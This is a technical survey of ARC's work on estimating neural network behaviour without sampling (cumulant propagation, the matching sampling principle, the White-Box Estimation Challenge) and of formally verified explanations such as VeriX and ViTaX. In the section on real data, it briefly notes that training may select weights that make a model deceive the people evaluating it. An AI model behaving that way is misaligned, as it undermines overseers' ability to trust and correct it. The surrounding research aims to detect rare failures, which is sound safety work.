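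In the 432-parameter network, ARC could identify the role of only some neurons. The sum of two of them tracks the largest number so far. At each step, one equals their previous sum, and the other equals the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. On the sequence 1, 3, 2, their values are 0 and 1, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 0, so the sums are 1, 3 and 3. Three more neurons help compare the latest number with the maximum of all the numbers so far or of all but one. ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network with 99% accuracy, but it needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network's method can't be exactly the same.

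Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, so their roles are hard to separate. Even the descriptions of neurons with known roles are approximate, and the errors matter more as the analysis moves to more complex neurons. ARC has not turned this partial understanding into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

Readers of the post have made some progress. Keane sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and showed that the calculation is linear once we know which ReLUs are active. Another reader fitted the inputs to four neurons with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared (R² = 0.992). Both explanations rely partly on observing the network as it runs, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce these patterns from the weights.

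ARC has set an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Because one estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, much as Wu did, or preferably over networks trained from different random seeds. Sampling is hard to match. At 95.3% accuracy, 10,000 random inputs give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points, and about 70 inputs give one of 2.5 points, the size of Wu's average overestimate. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks, and expects full understanding to be harder still.

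## Estimating average behaviour without sampling

Random sampling is a hard baseline to beat because it requires no understanding of the network. To estimate a network's average output, a program runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. For any network, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated attempts, and its expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N.

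Sampling fails to estimate the rate of events too rare to appear in the sample. If a network does something harmful on one input in a million, 10,000 random inputs will contain no example about 99% of the time. The estimate will then be zero, as it almost certainly would be if the true rate were one in a billion.

Knowing how a network works can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each holds on one in a million inputs and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but estimating the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million. The second method depends entirely on independence. If the three conditions always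 occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that an estimate based on a network's structure never has to be worse than sampling. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives this *matching sampling principle* in an average-case form: for every architecture and every degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture. Let M be the network, θ its weights, x a random input and G the estimator. With as much time as it takes to run the network about 1/ε² times, G should achieve

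E over θ of (G(θ, ε) − E over x of M(x))² ≤ ε² × (average variance of M(x)).

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs.

A more ambitious version covers every network, including trained ones, and gives the estimator an explanation about as long as the list of weights. ARC noticed that such an explanation could just contain the answer. The final version therefore gives the network a second input, c, and requires accurate estimates on average over random values of c. There are too many values of c for the explanation to contain an answer for each.

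ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical claim. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC illustrates this rule by asking for the average of a value assigned to each whole number up to 2³⁰: +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number.

Suppose you check 1,000 random numbers and find that 520 have the value +1 and 480 have the value −1, for a total of 40. A sampling estimate divides this total by 1,000 and gives 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the values are +1 half the time and unrelated to one another. The checked values then give no information about the rest, so the estimate divides 40 by the full 2³⁰ values and gives about 0.00000004. If the presumption is right, the true average is typically within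 about 0.00003 of zero, and the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate than sampling.

Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero but not that the values are unrelated, which ARC says would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The example also shows that a mechanistic estimator may use random numbers to decide what to check. The rule forbids only generalising from the checked cases to the unchecked ones.

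The same rule can produce absurd estimates. Suppose a network outputs 1 on every input, but the estimator has only an argument that the average should be 0. After checking 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and getting 1 each time, the estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, while sampling returns the correct answer, 1. ARC accepts this because it believes a short explanation exists for any such regularity, and the estimator should be able to use it.

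ARC expects to match sampling because a large discrepancy must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple argument gives 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs, which an explanation can include. Another is that only the first ten bits matter and, by chance, 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then only needs to identify those bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases.

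The principle has surprising consequences. As Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, it would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies. (Wilson Wu is the first author of this paper; the Wu who built the max-of-k estimator is Gabriel Wu.)

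### Cumulant propagation

The paper confirms a case of the principle for *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), networks in which layers of weights alternate with a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Every layer has the same width n, the weights are drawn at random from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate the network's average output over all inputs for one particular set of weights.

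The method, *cumulant propagation*, describes the distribution of each layer's activations with a list of *cumulants* and calculates each list from the previous layer's, without running any inputs through the network. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they describe how the distribution departs from one. For a single neuron, the third-order cumulant measures how lopsided the distribution is.

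Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants in a way that the method can calculate exactly. If z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the mean of z is w₁ times the mean of x₁ plus w₂ times the mean of x₂, and its variance is

w₁² Var(x₁) + 2w₁w₂ Cov(x₁, x₂) + w₂² Var(x₂).

Cumulants of order k follow the same pattern, with k weights multiplied together in every term.

The ReLU is harder. Suppose its input z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Negative inputs contribute nothing, so the mean output is

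∫₀^∞ z × e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ.

In the first layer of these networks, the variance of z is the sum of n squared weights, which is close to 2, so the mean output is about 0.56. The mean of the squared output is σ²/2, because the ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero. Subtracting the square of the mean gives an output variance of about 0.341σ².

These formulas are exact in the first layer, where z is Gaussian. The output of a ReLU is far from Gaussian, with a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of about 1.64. But the input to each neuron in the next layer is nearly Gaussian again, because it sums n of these outputs with random positive and negative weights. If 256 outputs were independent, the skewness of their weighted sum would typically be about 0.025. The remaining departure from a Gaussian shrinks as the width grows, and the higher cumulants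 measure it.

The method also needs the covariance between the outputs of two neurons. It finds this with a *Hermite expansion*, which rewrites the ReLU as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. For σ = 1, this gives

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

If two Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 have correlation c, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is 0.25c + 0.080c² + …. Each coefficient comes from the matching term of the expansion. Correlations between different neurons are typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. At that correlation, keeping only the first term underestimates the covariance by about 2%.

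But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the same shortcut would put its variance at 0.25 instead of 0.341, and making the network wider wouldn't reduce the error. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle terms in which a neuron appears more than once, by expanding powers of the ReLU as well as the ReLU itself.

Each further order takes much more computation. At width 256, there are 65,536 second-order entries, about 17 million third-order entries and 4.3 billion fourth-order entries, many of them duplicates. The method therefore sets a maximum order K and leaves out nearly everything above it. If K is odd, it also keeps one number that summarises part of the next order. With K = 1, for example, it tracks the means and the total variance, because the mean output of a ReLU depends on σ.

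This method relies on a presumption of independence when it cuts off the higher orders, because it assumes that any relationship among more than K neurons is too weak to matter. Gabriel Wu's estimator relied on a stronger presumption, treating all the output scores as independent.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions, as the width n grows. The error tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

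| Method | Condition on ε | Average squared error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | none | O(ε²) | O(n²/ε²) |
| Basic cumulant propagation | none beyond the above | O(ε²) | O(n²/ε²) |
| Factorised cumulant propagation | ε² at most of order 1/n² | O(ε²) | O(n/ε²) |

O(…) omits constant factors, which may depend on the number of layers. Sampling takes n²/ε² steps because it runs 1/ε² inputs through layers with n² weights each. The factorised version stores the largest table of cumulants in compressed form, which gives the same answer in about n times fewer steps when K is 3 or more.

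The case K = 2 shows how a saving of this size can arise. At width n = 256, updating a covariance matrix takes about as much computation as running 256 inputs through the layer. The squared error is of order 1/n², which sampling would need about 256² = 65,536 inputs to match. Ignoring constants, updating the covariance matrix therefore takes 256 times less computation than sampling to the same accuracy.

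These theorems bound the squared error averaged over random weights. At most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times that average, but the theorems don't show whether a given network is one of them. Unlike the max-of-K proofs, they therefore guarantee nothing about a particular network.

Sampling's guarantee is also only probabilistic, but the randomness comes from the inputs the estimator draws, so the guarantee applies to any fixed network. Cumulant propagation's guarantee requires the weights to be random, and training removes that randomness by selecting weights for their effect on the network's behaviour.

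The theorems don't cover ReLU networks either, because the ReLU isn't a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to general activation functions with more work. The current evidence for ReLU networks is experimental.

### Results on random ReLU networks

The experiments used widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and values of K from 1 to 4, with five random networks for each setting. Wu and colleagues found the true averages by running each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs, which took far more compute than any of the tested methods could use.

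With 4 hidden layers and width 256, the paper's best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. For the same amount of computation, the factorised versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with 2 hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times less with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at K = 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

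At large widths, the squared error shrank in proportion to 1/nᴷ, as the theory predicts. Removing the separate treatment of repeated neurons and the extra number for odd K stopped the error from shrinking with width. On narrow networks, a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse.

All these comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding duplicate work on symmetric tables that a better implementation could avoid. In the current code, operations that barely affect this count take up most of the running time. The savings in running time would therefore depend on further engineering, which Wu and colleagues expect to be possible.

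### Rare events and training

Cumulant propagation has its clearest advantage on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. For comparison, they sampled 5,695 inputs, which took about as much computation as cumulant propagation with K = 3. Once the probability fell below 1 in 5,695, sampling did worse than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

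The method can do this because it infers the tail of a distribution from its overall shape. If the input to the threshold is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.65, we can calculate that a value above 3 has a probability of about 2 in a million without ever observing one. The result is sensitive to the standard deviation, and at 0.66 the probability would be about 40% higher. The method also requires the tail to follow from the rest of the distribution. If a trained network contained a separate mechanism that one rare phrase switched on, that mechanism could have almost no effect on the low-order cumulants.

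In earlier work on this problem, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models. One was *activation extrapolation*, which Wu and colleagues consider similar in some respects to their own method. A later talk, *Low probability estimation*, reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling in that setting, and that the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights to work on the theory.

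ARC wants to use these estimates in training. A disastrous event that never appears among the training examples has no influence on ordinary training, but an estimate that accounts for the event could be used to steer the network away from it. Cumulant propagation makes this possible in principle because its estimates are differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect them.

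Wu and colleagues tested the idea by training a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. They call this *mechanistic distillation*. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with about the same computation per step. One possible reason is that the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins. The networks were also very narrow, and cumulant propagation is least accurate for narrow networks. They didn't test whether this kind of training prevents rare failures.

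### Deep networks and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

The method's error grows with depth, unlike sampling's. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements at width 256 roughly agree. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth increases without limit, or on a network of fixed width as the required error shrinks to zero.

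To find better methods, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

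In the first main round, by contrast, the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks had width 256 and, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), 32 layers, up from 8 in the warm-up. The budget was enough to run about 65,000 inputs through each network. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the entries on private test networks when it announced the result, so the scores below come from the public leaderboard or from contestants' own tests.

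Many strong entries ran the network on a fixed set of inputs spread very evenly in all directions. One of these, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference on the public networks. The score multiplies the squared error by the share of the budget used, which counts as at least one half, so part of this advantage can come from using less computation. The method isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it assumes that the chosen inputs represent all the others.

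Contestants also improved cumulant propagation. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), by jamesrahenry, a participant who used a language model to help digest the other entries, describes a version from Team Puffi that replaces the fourth-order cumulants with a compact approximation. On 30 networks, its squared error at layer 32 was 77% lower than that of the K = 3 method, but still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs.

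The same team had more success combining the two approaches. It ran 66,048 evenly spread inputs through each network, compared the average activations at layer 9 with a cumulant-based estimate, and used the difference to correct the final answer. According to jamesrahenry, the correction reduced the final squared error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

These results count against ARC's expectation about which methods would win, at least at this depth and budget. They don't contradict the theorems, which apply to networks of fixed depth as the width grows. They also don't refute the matching sampling principle, since there may be a better mechanistic estimator that nobody has submitted.

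For the second round, AIcrowd changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This reduces L/n from 1/8 to 1/64. Under the conjectured formula, the limit on the squared error falls by a factor of 64 for K = 2 and 512 for K = 3, while the new budget still allows only about 65,000 sampled inputs. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averages the two approaches, giving 75% of the weight to a form of covariance propagation and 25% to sampling. Its write-up reports a result 24.85% below its baseline on 100 public networks. AIcrowd set this round's deadline for 17 October 2026.

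ARC also offers prizes for the best algorithmic idea, and is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. The entries that score well may therefore not be the ones that make progress on ARC's research question.

### Trained networks and real data

Training can create strong relationships among many neurons at once, which cumulant propagation would discard. ARC doesn't expect the method to work even for a network with one hidden layer if the output weights can be chosen freely, because the largest cumulants may then be of high order. ARC has partly worked out a replacement for that case, which uses an explanation that provides information about the function the network computes.

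For deeper trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder, which a method like cumulant propagation could handle. Finding the structured part may require watching the network as it trains. ARC concedes that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate.

Real data poses a separate problem, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of inputs a deployed model receives. ARC proposes learning that distribution from samples and then analysing the network mechanistically on it. For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and we want to know how often they exceed 3. The true answer is 0.135%. With 10,000 samples, counting the values above 3 gives a typical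 error of 27% of the true answer. Estimating the mean from the same samples and using it to calculate the probability of exceeding 3 gives a typical error of about 3%.

This relies on samples, but ARC considers that acceptable for the data. Training selects weights that make a model look good to people, and may select weights that make it deceive them, but nothing has optimised the data in that way. The argument is weaker when some of the inputs come from people trying to make the model fail. The Gaussian example also assumes that the shape of the distribution is known in advance, which it isn't for ordinary text. ARC says it has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem.

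## Verified explanations of single decisions

A *verified explanation* addresses why a network gave one particular answer, such as labelling one photograph "beagle", which estimates of average behaviour don't explain. It is a set of input features, such as pixels, for which a verifier has proved that the answer stays the same if they keep their values, however the other features vary within a stated range.

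### Sufficient sets and importance scores

Later papers reuse a definition from Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*. (The first author is Min Wu, not the Gabriel Wu or Wilson Wu of earlier sections.) Let x be the input, f(x) the network's label for it, ε the largest allowed change to a feature, and S the set of features in the explanation. S is *sufficient* if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S and differs from it by at most ε in every other feature.

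This is a local robustness specification in which only some features vary, so a verifier can check it in one query. The set of all features always passes but explains nothing. A useful explanation should therefore also be *minimal*, meaning that letting any one of its features vary too could change the label. If no change of up to ε alters the label, the minimal set is empty, and only a larger ε can give an informative explanation.

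Attribution methods offer no such proof. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input and takes its scores from that model. Anchors, a related method, comes closer by searching for a set of features that almost always fixes the label, but it estimates this from samples.

Wu, Wu and Barrett illustrate the danger of unproved explanations with a network that diagnoses skin diseases. Such an explanation could hide a bias in the network by attributing a diagnosis to the patient's lesions alone, when patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses.

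### Freeing one feature at a time

The basic algorithm starts with every feature fixed and goes through them in some order. At each step, it lets the current feature vary along with those already freed, and the verifier looks for an input that changes the label. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the feature stays free. If it finds one, the feature joins the explanation and stays fixed.

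Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if 2a + b + c exceeds 1.5, where each feature can take any value from 0 to 1. The input is (1, 1, 1), which scores 4. The result depends on which feature the algorithm tries first:

| Order | Features that vary | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | b | 3 | free b |
| | b and c | 2 | free c |
| | a, b and c | 0 | keep a |
| a, b, c | a | 2 | free a |
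| | a and b | 1 | keep b |
| | a and c | 1 | keep c |

The first order gives the explanation {a}, and the second gives {b, c}. Both sets are sufficient and minimal, although they share no features. An attribution method might assign a score of 2 to a and 1 to each of the others, matching their weights. A reader couldn't tell from those scores that b and c are enough without a.

A failed check also produces a *counterfactual*, a concrete example of how the decision could have been different. When the algorithm keeps b in the second order, for example, the verifier has found an input such as (0, 0, 1), which scores 1 and gets the answer "no". VeriX returns a counterfactual for every feature it keeps, without extra computation.

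### Choosing the order

Of the six possible orders in the example, the four that start with b or c give {a}, and the two that start with a give {b, c}. A bad order can therefore make an explanation larger but not wrong, because the verifier checks every step. This lets VeriX order the features by an unproved ranking.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder than finding a minimal one. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks, so computer scientists believe it is harder than any problem in NP. It is hard because the search has to find a set that works for every allowed setting of the other features.

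The problem becomes easier if features don't interact. In the example, the score can fall by almost 2.5 before the answer changes. Freeing a can lower the score by 2, while freeing b or c can lower it by 1 each. To free as many features as possible, the algorithm should start with those that can lower the score least. It therefore frees b and c, which leaves {a} as the explanation. *Neural additive models* have the same structure, because they compute a separate contribution from each feature and add them up. For these models, the number of verifier queries needed to find a smallest set grows only linearly with the number of features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows a minimal explanation and a smallest one side by side for such a model.

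For ordinary networks, VeriX estimates how much each pixel matters by setting it to zero or inverting it and measuring the change in the network's confidence. It then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. An improved version, VeriX+, ranks pixels in a way that matches the specification more closely. It lets one pixel at a time vary by ε, uses bound propagation to calculate how low the predicted label's score could fall, and starts with the pixels that could lower it least.

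VeriX+ also checks pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can vary, the algorithm frees all of it at once. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half. With eight features, this takes two checks if all of them can vary and 11 if none can, compared with eight checks one at a time. Batches help most when the explanation is small. The algorithm also checks the most likely rival labels first, because it can stop as soon as it finds one that can replace the original label.

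### Explanation sizes on small networks

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured both versions on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). Each digit has 784 pixels, and each of the other images has 1,024. The table gives averages over the first 100 test images, excluding those with an empty explanation. Pixels could vary by 5% of their range for the digits and 1% for the others.

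| Dataset and network | VeriX: pixels kept | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

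The smaller explanations come from the better order, since the batches and the ranking of rival labels save time without changing the explanation. A third search method, QuickXplain, adjusts the order during the search. With the old order, it reduced the average explanation for the fully connected traffic-sign network from 529 pixels to 485, but with the new order it saved less than one pixel and took about 30% longer.

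Although these networks have only 20 ReLUs each, the explanations for the object images cover about half of the picture. The AAAI conference version, *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), also applies the method to transformers, testing it on aircraft taxiing and sentiment analysis. For one photograph from an aircraft's wing camera, the transformer's explanation was more compact than that of a fully connected network.

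### When the verifier runs out of time

On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time before it either proves that a pixel can vary or finds a counterfactual. VeriX+ then keeps the pixel in the explanation. The explanation stays sufficient, because fixing more pixels only reduces the number of inputs that the proof has to cover. But it may no longer be minimal, since some of its pixels may be there only because the verifier was too slow.

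In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tested networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. For the larger network on CIFAR-10, explanations took about seven hours per image and kept 731 pixels on average. The verifier had found no counterfactual for any of those pixels, so the size of such an explanation may reflect the verifier's limits more than the network's behaviour.

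Their remedy is to make the time limit part of the definition. A *verifier-optimal* explanation sorts the features into three groups:

- the *invariants*, which the verifier proves can all vary together;
- the *unknowns*, for which it reaches no conclusion;
- the *counterfactuals*, each of which lets the verifier find an input that changes the label when it varies together with the invariants and the unknowns.

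The unknowns and the counterfactuals together form the explanation. A complete verifier leaves no unknowns, and the definition then reduces to the ordinary one.

The main change to the algorithm is that unknown features, those on which the verifier times out, keep varying in later checks. De Palma and colleagues demonstrate this on a nine-input network trained on breast cancer data. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can vary, finds a counterfactual for feature 6, and times out on feature 7. The standard method then fixes feature 7, frees feature 8, and times out on feature 9, so it returns {6, 7, 9} with only one counterfactual. The new method lets feature 7 keep varying, and the verifier then finds counterfactuals for features 8 and 9. The new explanation is larger, {6, 7, 8, 9}, but only feature 7 is unknown.

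The example also shows a flaw in the published definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to free any further feature alongside the invariants alone. But the standard method had already proved that feature 8 can vary together with features 1 to 5, so the counterfactual for feature 8 depends on feature 7 varying too. Although the set is still sufficient, it contains a feature that the verifier could have freed.

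The new method runs much faster, probably because the larger range of variation makes counterfactuals easier to find, and a check ends as soon as the verifier finds one.

| Network and dataset | Standard: pixels kept | Standard: time | Verifier-optimal: pixels kept | Of these, with a counterfactual | Verifier-optimal: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 248 | 45 min | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
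| 25,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 461 | 2.5 h | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 452 | 4 h | 457 | 207 | 74 min |
| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 731 | 7.1 h | 733 | 467 | 109 min |

The averages cover only ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one. Both networks had also undergone certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that both are small compared with many networks in use.

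### Reusing work between queries

Finding a minimal explanation takes a lot of computation because it requires many queries, whereas *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that checking one given set takes a single query. The many queries are very similar, since they concern the same network and input and usually differ by only one feature. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) therefore treats them as one family of related problems.

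De Palma and colleagues' algorithm, FaVeX, exploits the similarity in two ways. It starts each branch-and-bound search from the case splits of the previous one. It also saves the input that came closest to changing the label and starts the next search for a counterfactual there, varying only the newly added feature. Separately, FaVeX checks pixels in batches until a check on a single pixel fails, then checks the rest one by one.

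On a network with 100 ReLUs, this reduced the average time for a CIFAR-10 explanation from 198 seconds with batches alone to 14 seconds. The restricted counterfactual search gave most of the improvement on the small networks. On the large ones, reusing case splits didn't help, and checking in batches throughout was usually slower than checking pixel by pixel because the explanations were large. FaVeX was still the fastest method there, but by a smaller margin.

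### Ruling out one dangerous mistake

Confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h speed limit is more dangerous than confusing it with a "no passing" sign. ViTaX, the method in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), therefore lets the user name one label to rule out. It ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects that label's score, then looks for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all vary by ε without the named label overtaking the original one.

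ViTaX needs few queries because it only has to find where the run of features ends. In the paper's example with 16 features, it tests the first 16, 8, 4, 6 and 5 features, and returns the first five. It took 12 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 700 for VeriX, and 47 seconds on a traffic-sign network, compared with 1,536. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with VeriX+.

ViTaX is faster than VeriX because it proves something different. It returns features that may change, whereas VeriX returns features that must stay fixed. ViTaX's proof also concerns only the named label, so it doesn't rule out a change to a third label.

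This difference makes the published comparison of set sizes misleading. Wang and colleagues count a smaller set as better for both methods, and report 121 pixels on MNIST for ViTaX against 472 for VeriX. A smaller set is a stronger result for VeriX, because fewer pixels have to stay fixed, but for ViTaX, with the same ranking, it means that the verifier proved less. When Wang and colleagues replaced an exact solver with an approximate one, the average set shrank from 130 pixels to 111, which they listed as an improvement.

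ViTaX also handled image networks with up to 694,000 parameters in under 70 seconds, using a solver named CP-Star. These results may not be strict proofs, because the paper that Wang and colleagues cite for CP-Star is about *probabilistic* robustness analysis. Their test on a small network also suggests this. The average set was slightly larger with CP-Star than with the exact solver (130.3 pixels against 129.7), and a sound solver should never accept a set that an exact one rejects.

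### Verified sets against LIME and Anchors

In the same study, Wang and colleagues compared different explanations by keeping each one's features fixed, replacing the others with features from images of the named label, and counting how often the network did not switch to that label. They had adapted LIME and Anchors to look for small sets of features that preserve the label with high probability.

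| Dataset | Method | Features kept | Seconds | Trials without a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LIME | 44 | 3.4 | 93% |
| | Anchors | 42 | 4.1 | 94% |
| | VeriX | 472 | 700 | 99% |
| GTSRB | LIME | 47 | 4.7 | 60% |
| | Anchors | 75 | 8.7 | 56% |
| | VeriX | 765 | 1,536 | 93% |

On the traffic signs, the verified sets held up far better, but they were at least ten times larger and took more than a hundred times longer to compute. Part of the advantage must come from their size, since a larger set leaves less of the image to replace. VeriX also falls short of 100%, which is consistent with its proofs because they only cover changes of up to ε, and replacing a pixel can change it by much more.

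### What the guarantee leaves out

The choice of ε limits what a verified explanation can reveal. In the skin disease example, a proof that allows each pixel to change by up to 1% covers only one photograph and slight variations of it. It doesn't cover patients with a different skin tone, because their photographs differ by far more than 1%. A verified explanation could therefore leave out skin tone and miss the same bias.

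One reply is that a wider range would make the explanations less useful, because if the other pixels could take any value, the explanation would often have to include much of the image. Min Wu and colleagues consider unbounded changes too lenient in some cases for this reason, and De Palma and colleagues regard some limit as necessary for meaningful explanations of complex models. This justifies having an ε, but the user still has to choose its value. Wang and colleagues list this choice among the limitations of their method because it requires knowledge of the application.

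A minimal set can also mislead a reader who takes it for a list of everything that matters. Someone who sees only {b, c} in the three-feature example might conclude that a is irrelevant, although a has the largest weight. *VeriX* calls the freed features "irrelevant". Verifier-optimal explanations also depend on the order. For the largest network on CIFAR-10, the number of pixels with a counterfactual ranged from 467 to 729, depending on the ranking.

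The most practical objection is that people learn little from a set of several hundred pixels. Wu, Wu and Barrett answer that the sets are large partly because the decision depends on that much of the image. Their explanation of a handwritten 2 includes black background pixels as well as the white stroke, because the digit could be a 0 or a 3 if some of the background were white. An explanation that highlighted only the stroke would be easier to read but would leave out part of what the decision depends on.

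Min Wu and colleagues add that the size of an explanation is informative. For one MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. Size also helps detect images of a kind the network was never trained on. A CIFAR-10 image had a larger explanation than a digit about 93% of the time, and for traffic signs the figure was 98%. Explanation size separated unfamiliar images from digits better than the network's own confidence did. This makes verified explanations useful as a warning signal, though a slow one, but no easier to understand.

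De Palma and colleagues concede that standard explanations of their larger networks are too coarse to be very meaningful, and suggest looking at the counterfactual pixels instead. In one of their MNIST examples, these pixels cover only a small part of the image and show how the digit could turn into another. But verifier-optimal explanations for the largest MNIST network contain an average of 207 counterfactual pixels.

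None of these papers tests whether verified explanations help people. Min Wu and colleagues leave that question for future work, and Wang and colleagues say studies with domain experts are still needed.

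## Verifying circuits and replacement networks

The procedure that frees pixels one at a time also works on a network's internal parts. It starts with the whole network and removes one component after another, as long as a verifier can prove the remaining circuit still behaves like the original. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used this method to find circuits in small image networks.

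### Robust inputs and robust patching

Ablation tests a circuit only on the inputs and replacement values that the researcher chose. Hadad and colleagues, who call the replacement *patching*, define one guarantee for a whole range of inputs and another for a whole range of replacement values. Let f_G(z) be the network's output on an input z, and let f_C(z | α) be the circuit's output when the removed components hold the values α. A circuit is *input-robust* if, for one fixed choice of α,

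|f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of a reference input.

It is *patching-robust* if, for each reference input x,

|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that the removed components take on some input near x.

In the main experiments on classifiers, the output being compared is the score of the correct label.

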